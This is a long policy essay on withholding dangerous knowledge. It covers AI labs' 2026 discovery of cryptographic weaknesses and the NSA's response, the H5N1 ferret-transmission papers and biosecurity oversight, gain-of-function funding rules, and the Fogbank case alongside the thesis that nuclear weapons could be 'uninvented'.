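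Export-grade encryption was still in use in 2015, fifteen years after the US government abandoned the rules that had produced it. Software companies had built it into browsers and web servers in the 1990s, and many servers continued to accept it so that old programs could still connect. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack, called FREAK, in which someone intercepting a connection could trick both ends into using an export-grade key, then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable. A related attack, Logjam, followed in May and affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. The people exposed included Americans, whose encryption the rules had never been meant to weaken.

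### The findings of 2026

By 2026 engineers were replacing the public-key methods of the 1970s and their successors, because a large quantum computer could break them. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published "post-quantum" replacements that rely on different mathematical problems. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order brought federal agencies' deadline for finishing the change forward from 2035 to 2030.

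On December 2 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He had learned of it through classified channels and would not identify the algorithms, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

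Anthropic and OpenAI came forward on December 5, saying in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping customers develop attacks of this kind.

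According to the joint statement, the NSA's warning is unrelated to the attack that Anthropic published on November 30 on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, although Otto linked the two. The published attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser explains, so nobody could use it for the foreseeable future. Within a week, Anthropic both published this attack and withheld another result, about ciphers that people rely on today.

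Secrecy had begun months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

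On December 6, Reuters gave more details in a story that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources told Reuters that, at the NSA's request, all three companies had paused AI research on breaking ciphers, Anthropic since October and Google since November, though VandeHei was not sure that all three had. The sources also said the NSA was considering requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive work on cryptography, and requiring that the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

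### The dispute over the pause

Geo News quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and saying that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that discoverers should sometimes hold back details while others repair the systems at risk, but objects to slowing the research itself. People trust ciphers because experts have tried for decades to break them and failed. Nor can anyone assume that a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her approvingly in their statement, which did not mention a pause.

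The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If both figures are right and Chinese laboratories are working on the same problems, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. But a pause also leaves fewer findings to steal, and China could get a finding faster by stealing it than through its own research. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows enough to compare the risk of losing the lead with the risk of theft.

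Two laboratories found weaknesses separately within a few months, so others may soon do the same. But the two companies have similar models, read the same literature and hire from the same small group of people, so their discoveries are less independent than those of GCHQ and Stanford. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. A laboratory with weaker models or less computing power might need much longer.

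The government's announcement has itself made rediscovery more likely by showing that it is possible. Before December 2, a foreign code-breaker could reasonably have doubted that such a search was worth the effort. Now every agency knows that some widely used cipher has a flaw in its mathematics and that an AI model can help find it. The companies' refusal to give dates therefore makes sense, since the dates might show how hard the search was. Soghoian complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the public has only "breadcrumbs" and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, but rival governments have more people to study the same information.

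Officials could hardly have kept the discovery completely secret, because operators would then have had no reason to hurry. But more exact instructions about what to replace would also have given attackers a better idea of where to look. As a compromise, officials recommended the new standards in general without identifying the flaw.

The proposed clearances would revive the control over research that failed in the late 1970s. The NSA could not stop a conference in 1977, because a few mathematicians could work out the ideas on paper. The findings of 2026 came from models that only a handful of companies can build, and the NSA can contact all of the American ones directly. The government's new advantage will shrink as the computing needed for the same result becomes cheaper.

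### Replacing the system instead of keeping the secret

Officials can stop using a broken cipher, but they have no similar remedy for a leaked bomb design. Once everyone has moved to a standard without the flaw, knowing about the flaw no longer helps anyone read new messages, so it has to stay secret only until the replacement is finished.

Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and that people with up-to-date devices will get the rest automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned. Britain still expects its highest-priority systems to take until the end of 2030.

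Replacement comes too late for messages that someone has already recorded. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now, and they could decrypt them once they have a method. Michele Mosca, a researcher in quantum computing, devised a simple test for this danger. Let *x* be the number of years for which a message must stay secret, *y* the years until the replacement is finished, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old cipher. If

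*x* + *y* > *z*,

an attacker will be able to read some messages while they are still sensitive.

Suppose that medical records must stay private for ten years, a hospital takes three years to replace its cipher, and attackers will be able to break the old one in five. A record sent just before the change must stay private until year 13, but attackers can read it from year 5, so it is exposed for eight years. If keeping a finding secret delays the attackers by two years, the exposure falls to six. Finishing the replacement two years sooner has the same effect. But if a spy has already copied the finding, secrecy adds nothing, while a faster replacement still protects every record sent after it.

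The test is less demanding for systems that use cryptography only to check identity, such as a bank confirming that a payment order is genuine. An attacker gains nothing by forging last year's login, so *x* is close to zero and the bank only has to finish migrating before the attack becomes practical.

Equipment may be harder to replace than software. The NSA has warned, DiMolfetta reports, that some devices bought today may be impossible to secure later. Even where changing a cipher is easy, an old one can stay in use for a long time, as the servers that still accepted export-grade keys in 2015 show. The new standards may not last either. After its November result, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of them over the long run. The NSA therefore also emphasizes building systems whose ciphers operators can replace again, according to Otto.

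## The H5N1 papers and other withheld pathogen research

People cannot replace their immune systems the way engineers replace a broken cipher, and a vaccine against a new strain of influenza takes months to make. In the 2009 pandemic, the first doses reached the American public about six months after scientists identified the virus. Biologists who discover something dangerous about influenza therefore want to warn the people who make vaccines and watch for outbreaks, without helping anyone who might start an outbreak. In 2011 and 2012, American officials tried and failed to do both with two papers on bird flu.

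### Two viruses that spread between ferrets

The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does. By 2012, the World Health Organization had counted 583 confirmed cases and 344 deaths since 2003, according to *Live debate airs major divisions in H5N1 research battle*, a report by the University of Minnesota research centre CIDRAP (2012). Most patients had caught the virus from birds. In 2006, when nobody knew whether it could spread easily among mammals, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments to find out. NIH later funded several, including one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and another by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo.

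Each team produced an altered virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads in people. Fouchier's was a form of H5N1, while Kawaoka's was a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu virus. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Cohen (2012), in *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1*, he said there that his virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu, and he later called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

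The American government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that could advise the government but not forbid publication. The government had created the board after the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that scientists had pushed for such a board because they feared that the government would otherwise censor them. By the end of 2011 the government had asked the board to review only six papers, and it had never recommended withholding anything before the two on H5N1.

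Board members feared a virus as deadly as H5N1 that spread as fast as seasonal flu. Some virologists disputed H5N1's death rate. Peter Palese of Mount Sinai School of Medicine argued that the 59 percent figure was far too high because doctors counted only people sick enough to go to hospital. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP, replied that surveys meeting WHO standards had found signs of past infection in only 26 of 5,533 people, so there could not be many uncounted mild cases. He added that a virus 20 times less deadly would still cause the worst flu pandemic in history. One-twentieth of 59 percent is about 3 percent, slightly above the usual estimates for the 1918 pandemic.

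The board also worried about how easily others could repeat the work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked the idea of cutting anything from the papers. He told *Nature* that he changed his mind because the experiments seemed too easy to copy and he did not want to "put a recipe out there" (carried by *Scientific American* as "Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu").

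### The call for redaction

On November 21, 2011, after more than five weeks of review, the board unanimously recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers' conclusions but leave out the methods and other details. The government announced the advice on December 20. According to the official statements, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board wanted the conclusions published so that governments would know H5N1 could adapt to mammals and would prepare. The authors and editors agreed to cooperate, but the editors first wanted to know how scientists with a genuine need would get the missing details.

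On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that for 60 days they would stop making such viruses and stop experimenting with those they had. Other work on H5N1 continued. The moratorium eventually lasted about a year, until January 2013.

The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva on February 16 and 17. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". They preferred to publish both papers in full, once experts had reviewed the safety of the laboratories and someone had explained to the public why the work was worth doing. They wanted the moratorium to continue until then.

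Both sides relied on the fact that the methods were ordinary. The board argued that journals should not print a recipe that others could easily follow, while the Geneva group argued that a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what the editors had removed. Both arguments may be right, because they concern different readers. An experienced virologist might have filled the gaps, but someone with less training might not, so redaction could have reduced the number of people able to copy the work even if it did not contain the knowledge. At a public debate in February, Osterholm and Casadevall accepted that nobody could keep the details secret for long, but thought a delay was worth having.

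### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The board's plan depended on a system for passing the withheld details to approved scientists, but none existed. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need such a system. He said he told the board this, to no effect. The board's 2007 report had also recommended planning for restricted publication, but scientists resisted new rules and the government largely did not act on the report's recommendations. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job".

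Setting up a system within a few weeks to share the details only with approved scientists raised legal problems. American export rules exempt research that scientists are free to publish, but they would have applied to withheld details sent to approved scientists abroad. Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Officials would also have had to decide who qualified, who would enforce confidentiality in dozens of countries, and who would be liable for a leak.

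Withholding the details also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of argument, WHO members had agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Indonesia and other countries had complained that they supplied samples but could not afford the vaccines companies developed from them. If the US government withheld results from work on such viruses, those countries might stop sending samples, which would weaken the surveillance that the details were meant to help.

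Barbara Jasny, an editor at *Science*, estimated that about 1,000 people had already seen Fouchier's data, including 800 at the Malta conference. If each of 1,000 people leaked a secret on average once in a thousand years, it would have a 50% chance of getting out within about eight months, even if no one rediscovered it. This calculation probably overstates the chance of the full methods leaking, because most of the Malta audience had seen only a talk. But any of them could have told a capable laboratory which approach had worked.

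While reviewing the two papers, the board learned that other researchers were close to publishing further work on how H5N1 spreads. Fouchier and Kawaoka had also reached similar results at nearly the same time using different approaches. Their discoveries were not fully independent, since one agency had asked for such experiments and funded both teams. But even if the two papers had been censored, everyone in the field would still have had the same question and the standard methods for answering it.

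### The vote in March

On February 29 Fouchier told a meeting in Washington that people had misunderstood the danger. He said his virus spread less readily than seasonal flu, and ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. Cohen found this hard to reconcile with what Fouchier had said in Malta. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded both teams, said Fouchier was mostly explaining old data more clearly. All seven board members Cohen contacted said that, at first sight, the clarification did not change their views.

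The board met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. By then officials had effectively ruled out redaction, so members could only recommend publishing each paper in full or not at all. The 18 voting members present unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

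The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the viruses they described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It still supported withholding in principle, and said that Fouchier should leave out any additional information that would make such a combination possible. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would already help someone cause harm, since the altered virus seemed to them as dangerous as the natural one. Keim said that even the 12 in the majority were uneasy about how dangerous the altered virus was.

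The reversal is therefore weaker evidence about the danger of the papers than it first appears. Members had new explanations and a classified security briefing, but they also faced a different choice. Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access to some of the data. A member who thought redaction best and a total ban worst would have voted for redaction in November and for publication in March without changing their view of the risk.

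Osterholm, who had supported the research itself, objected to how officials ran the meeting. On April 12 he wrote to the board's director at NIH that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* describes the letter, which was leaked to *Nature*. Osterholm complained that most of the invited experts did this kind of research and had an interest in the result. He also objected that nobody from front-line flu surveillance was there to say whether the data would help, and he called the security briefing useless. He warned that the board had only postponed the problem, because Fouchier had mentioned a further result that would raise the same questions when he tried to publish it.

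The director disagreed with him, and some members who voted to publish said they had followed their consciences. But NIH had funded the experiments, ran the board and paid for many board members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind. The board's ties to NIH make its vote weaker evidence that publication was safe, though they don't prove that the vote was wrong.

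### What publication was meant to achieve

Supporters of publication expected two practical benefits. Laboratories that monitored flu in birds, pigs and people could look for the changes Fouchier and Kawaoka had identified, and treat any virus with them as a more urgent threat. Health officials could also use the data to choose which strains to stockpile vaccines against. The March majority found these benefits more convincing than in November, partly because of new, unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in the wild.

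In 2012 few surveillance programmes could have used the data in this way. Laurie Garrett of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that most H5N1 samples were fragmentary and that poorer countries could not routinely analyse them. The dissenters on the board added that natural viruses might adapt by a different route, so looking for the laboratory changes could distract people from the ones that mattered. Sequencing has since become much cheaper, and scientists now routinely check new H5N1 samples for known signs of adaptation to mammals, though it is harder to find a case in which this knowledge prevented an outbreak.

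The case for withholding had a similar weakness, because no one had a plan for how to use a year or two of secrecy. The board's members called for an international discussion and an agreement on rules, but had no way to bring about either by a particular date.

### The Dutch licence

NIH accepted the board's advice on April 20, but Dutch officials held that Fouchier still needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington, because European rules on dual-use goods also cover technical information. Joseph Meyer of the NSA had made much the same argument against cryptographers in 1977. Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic scientific research, but he applied under protest, and the Dutch government granted the licence in late April.

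His employer challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, reasoning that the experiments had a practical aim and so fell outside the exemption. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether a scientist needs a licence to publish. The export rules gave the Dutch government a legal power to stop the paper, which the American board lacked, but the government allowed publication.

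*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven months after the board first recommended withholding its details.

### Three other publication decisions

The board had faced a similar question in 2005, when researchers sequenced the remaining genes of the 1918 influenza virus and rebuilt the virus. The 1918 pandemic killed more than 20 million people, and at least 40 million by most modern estimates. The board recommended publishing both papers in full and asked only that the authors explain the benefits to public health. Keim later said he had some regrets, because the board had decided quickly and the case raised many of the same issues as H5N1. Much of the world's population had some immunity to descendants of the 1918 virus, which made it less frightening than a bird flu to which almost nobody had been exposed. The genome has been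 public ever since, so anyone who now thinks the decision was a mistake can only try to control what people do with it.

In 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a Canadian team's account of rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. The team wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics said that good vaccines already existed and that the paper would help anyone who wanted to recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. The journal's review committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The team had already told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017, so rejecting the paper would have kept some details out of print but not the fact that horsepox could be rebuilt.

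Withholding worked best with a botulinum toxin. In October 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported finding an apparently new type of the toxin in a sick baby. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against this one. The scientists published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until there was a treatment. Within about two years, government scientists had found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin, and the sequence was public.

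Withholding the sequence was easier than redacting the flu papers for several reasons. One public laboratory had found the bacterium, and it had not presented the sequence at a conference. The sequence was also a single item, and the rest of the paper was still useful without it. Most importantly, everyone could tell when to end the secrecy because that depended on a treatment laboratories could test, so the two years served as an adaptation window with a defined task to finish.

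The case was an easy test of temporary withholding, though, because defenders only had to discover that an existing antitoxin worked, and there is no sign that anyone was trying to obtain the sequence. Withholding it also kept other researchers from readily checking the claim that the toxin was new. When they studied the toxin, they found a hybrid of known types. Had they seen the sequence at once, they might have guessed sooner which antitoxin to try.

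### From papers to grants

By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the experiment is finished, the virus exists and many people know the result. After 2012, American policy therefore shifted its focus to the earlier stage when scientists apply for funding. The table lists the main steps in controlling gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

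| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Federal agencies had to identify and monitor risky projects that they funded |
| October 2014 | Funding pause | NIH stopped paying for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| December 2017 | Review framework | The pause ended, and officials reviewed such projects before funding them |
| May 2024 | Broader oversight policy | Universities and funders would assess more kinds of research from May 2025 |
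| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies suspended projects that might be dangerous |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Federal agencies may not fund work with any of seven dangerous outcomes |

Refusing a grant is simpler than suppressing a paper because the government does not have to defend a prior restraint in court and there are no results to leak. It also reduces the risk of the virus itself escaping, which redaction never addressed. The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories, and The Verge Today (2017) mentions mishandled anthrax, bird flu, Ebola and smallpox. But reviewers have to predict the result of an experiment. The panel that asked for the H5N1 studies in 2006 paid close attention to laboratory safety, but one member said that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

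After review under the 2017 framework, officials cleared Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories to resume the kind of experiments that had caused the dispute. Critics complained that the government did not publish the reviewers' names or reasoning.

The 2024 policy hardly had a chance to operate. NIH (2025) had planned to apply it from May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed the order calling for a replacement. The White House took more than a year to produce one. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, covers any harmful biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists of agents. It bars federal funding for research that would make an agent more harmful or more transmissible, help it evade immunity or treatment, or bring back an extinct one, if the consequences could be serious. An independent body must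 review projects that might come close to these outcomes. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for biology for up to five years.

The last of the barred outcomes would cover reconstructing the 1918 virus again, as government scientists helped to do in 2005. The ban probably would not have stopped the horsepox work, which an American company paid for and a Canadian university carried out. The policy asks universities that receive federal money to report risky research paid for by others, but the government accepts that only Congress can extend the ban to all American research. Purely computational work also remains eligible for federal funding. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of denying it funds.

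Journals are in much the same position as in 2012. The new policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review for sensitive manuscripts, but it does not create the system for sharing details selectively that the board called for in December 2011 and March 2012.

Several scientists think the new rules are too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said they could be too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the United States should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting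 research that could help detect and treat disease.

Agencies were supposed to explain the rules to universities by mid-November 2026, although another passage of the policy gives them until January. In late November, *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance and said the projects NIH had flagged remained paused. Some scientists had by then been waiting for well over a year.

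The government is also tightening control of synthetic DNA. From July 2027, researchers with NIH money must buy it only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. A similar rule for machines that make DNA in the laboratory starts that October. Unlike rules on papers or grants, screening can protect against someone who already has a published genome, as long as the supplier recognises the order as dangerous and the buyer cannot go elsewhere.

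### What the absence of known misuse proves

No public evidence links the H5N1 papers, the 1918 genome or the horsepox paper to an attack or a weapons programme. A government could still have used them, since a secret programme might leave no trace even if the papers had saved it a year of work.

Suppose that after publication there was a constant probability *p* each year of an attack that people could trace to the H5N1 papers. The probability of seeing none in 14 years is

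(1 − *p*)¹⁴.

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of 14 quiet years is 87 percent, so we should expect a quiet period. Even if *p* were 19 percent, the chance would still be about 5 percent. The record rules out the idea that publication would almost always lead quickly to a catastrophe. But a 1 percent annual risk of an attack that killed a million people would mean an average of 10,000 deaths a year, and we can't distinguish that risk from zero after 14 years without an attack.

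The lack of attacks also has several possible explanations. Few people want to start a pandemic, which could kill their own families and allies. Those who do may lack the materials, the laboratory or the tacit skill, the absence of which has held back even state weapons programmes. The 2001 anthrax attack, which led to the creation of the board, supports the second explanation. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory who already had the bacteria and the training, but he died before the evidence could be tested at trial.

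If the need for skill and materials protects the public, publication may have been fairly safe in 2012 but could become less safe as laboratory work gets easier. The papers will still be available decades later, so a decision that looked reasonable in 2012 also has to hold for much more capable readers. The advisory board could not estimate who those readers would be, and its votes on the two papers concerned only the near term.

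## Lost technical knowledge and the idea of uninventing weapons

Governments have rarely managed to recall knowledge, but organisations sometimes lose it by accident. This can happen when a factory closes and its staff retire, leaving nobody who can repeat their work. The best-documented modern case comes from the American nuclear arsenal, even though the government had strong reasons to keep the skill.

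### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, but the government ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled almost all the equipment. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

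NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks and sensibly planned to build a new factory early enough to leave two years for practice, make small batches in a surviving pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. The factory opened about a year late, partly because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money after 2003 and only partly resumed. NNSA dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had called that kind of assumption "often wrong".

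In March 2007 the final batches were found to be faulty. A crash effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Less than a third of that, $22 million, was the direct cost of relearning the process and solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for work on a substitute, and $24 million kept an assembly plant ready during the delay.

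Scientists at Los Alamos explained the fault in their laboratory's journal in 2009. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, their article disclosed that NNSA had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of the material. The scientists found, according to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, that the original Fogbank had contained an impurity it needed to work, and that modern cleaning methods were removing the source of that impurity from the ingredients. The first producers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete set of their instructions would have left it out. Harry Collins's laser builders had likewise depended on a detail they never thought to mention. Once the Los Alamos scientists understood the impurity, they could control it better than their predecessors had.

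In a statement included in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it had never lost the Fogbank recipe. It said it had met the usual difficulties of starting a complex factory, which retirements made worse. The Center had already argued, in *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009), that people were mistaking bad management for a loss of expertise. Both sides had something at stake. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* says that people had used the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads, which disarmament groups did not want.

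NNSA had lost knowledge and then managed the recovery badly. Bad management explains the missed deadline well, since GAO noted that the factory and the warhead were late by almost exactly the same amount. It does not explain why NNSA needed two years of practice to make something it had made before, or why nobody knew about the impurity.

NNSA was nevertheless making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about eight years after deciding to start again, and said the new material was at least as good as the old. Laboratories also expected to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. For the B61 bomb, the agency no longer made one of the materials it needed and failed to develop a replacement, so it took the original material from older bombs it was dismantling.

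### The argument that weapons could be uninvented

Long before the Fogbank report, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could disappear in this way. They reasoned that building a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as documents, and that tacit knowledge fades if its holders stop practising and train no successors. If design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the skill would vanish, and anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them. The weapons would then have been uninvented in an important but "qualified" sense.

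One kind of evidence they offered was how badly the Manhattan Project's physicists had underestimated the work. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection that includes a longer version of the argument, MacKenzie recounts that the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff. The basic idea of the bomb had been clear at the start, and most of the newcomers worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

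MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By then designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but these left out some of the physics. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured result, and they relied on judgement to decide when to trust the program. A newcomer with a suitable physics degree needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. By one designer's count, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another designer had tried and failed to write a classified textbook of everything they knew.

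As MacKenzie acknowledges, some of this testimony is less reliable because it came from people who were fighting a ban on nuclear tests and wanted to show that their skills would decline without testing. They had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons that left little room for error. Simpler and heavier designs tolerate more error, so they may need less judgement.

The other evidence came from later weapons programmes. By the dates MacKenzie gives, countries that started later did not generally finish much faster, though they should have if written knowledge were enough.

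| Country | Start of programme | First nuclear explosion | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | About 10 |

Britain is the most interesting case because it had both documents and people. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Under a 1944 plan, the research establishment would have had fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon itself. The mission's members had not worked on every part of the bomb, and knowing what a finished part should be like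 was not enough to make it.

But the table also reflects how much money and nuclear material each country had. The Soviet Union spent much of its four years finding uranium and building reactors. MacKenzie also admits that every country's first test seems to have succeeded, which is a problem for the view that local skill is decisive. Only the second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, began badly. It had access to the documents at Los Alamos, but its first two tests in 1953 fizzled and its third produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. However, its designers had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so their failures are better evidence about the difficulty of inventing something new than about the difficulty of following instructions.

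In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis adds a case in which materials were less of an obstacle. According to news reports, China gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982 and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's development of its own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. If the reports are accurate, this is better evidence for the importance of skill than the British case, but news reports about secret programmes are not a firm basis for judging how quickly those programmes progressed.

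### Is reinvention the same as uninvention?

The evidence supports the claim that making nuclear weapons requires skill that documents don't convey. The conclusion that the weapons could therefore be "uninvented" is much less secure, because it depends on MacKenzie's view that relearning a lost skill need not be any easier than learning it the first time.

Even if individual skills were lost, a country rebuilding an arsenal would start with much that the physicists of 1942 lacked. It would know that the bomb works, and it would have far better computers and the textbooks, which MacKenzie and Spinardi agree will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. MacKenzie concedes that newcomers can also learn from earlier programmes roughly how hard the task is, and that some of the necessary skills exist in civilian nuclear power and ordinary arms manufacture. He also can't rule out an easier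 route to a crude weapon. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi go a little further and accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly.

Equipment can also replace skills. Dennis describes how a now standard method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Today laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Even if one generation loses a skill, the next might therefore no longer need it.

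Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will cause more early failures, raise its cost and slow it down. The evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger claim. Understood this way, the uninvention thesis is a version of the rate reading. It disproves the idea that a capability, once gained, is permanent, but it doesn't show that a determined state could be prevented from regaining it.

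The thesis also included the prediction that countries could lose knowledge under a ban on nuclear tests even if they kept their weapons. The United States stopped testing in 1992. President Clinton ordered the laboratories to stay ready to test within two to three years, and they held exercises and kept a list of retired specialists to call on. But as Ritchie recounts, a 2021 study by a Johns Hopkins University laboratory found that the country would struggle to meet that deadline. The test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired Los Alamos official, had already said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

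But the laboratories kept their weapons after nuclear testing stopped. They spent heavily on simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and continued to vouch for the arsenal each year. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and the sociologist Christopher Henke, whose work Ritchie discusses, use the term "repair" for how the laboratories rebuilt their equipment, changed how they produced and judged knowledge, and persuaded others that the new methods could replace the old. MacKenzie and Spinardi were right that a practice would decay, but they underestimated how far a well-funded institution could change what it needed to know. Such institutions now also make deliberate efforts to preserve their knowledge. In an issue of its magazine devoted to knowledge, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its archives and a new approach to teaching people about weapons.

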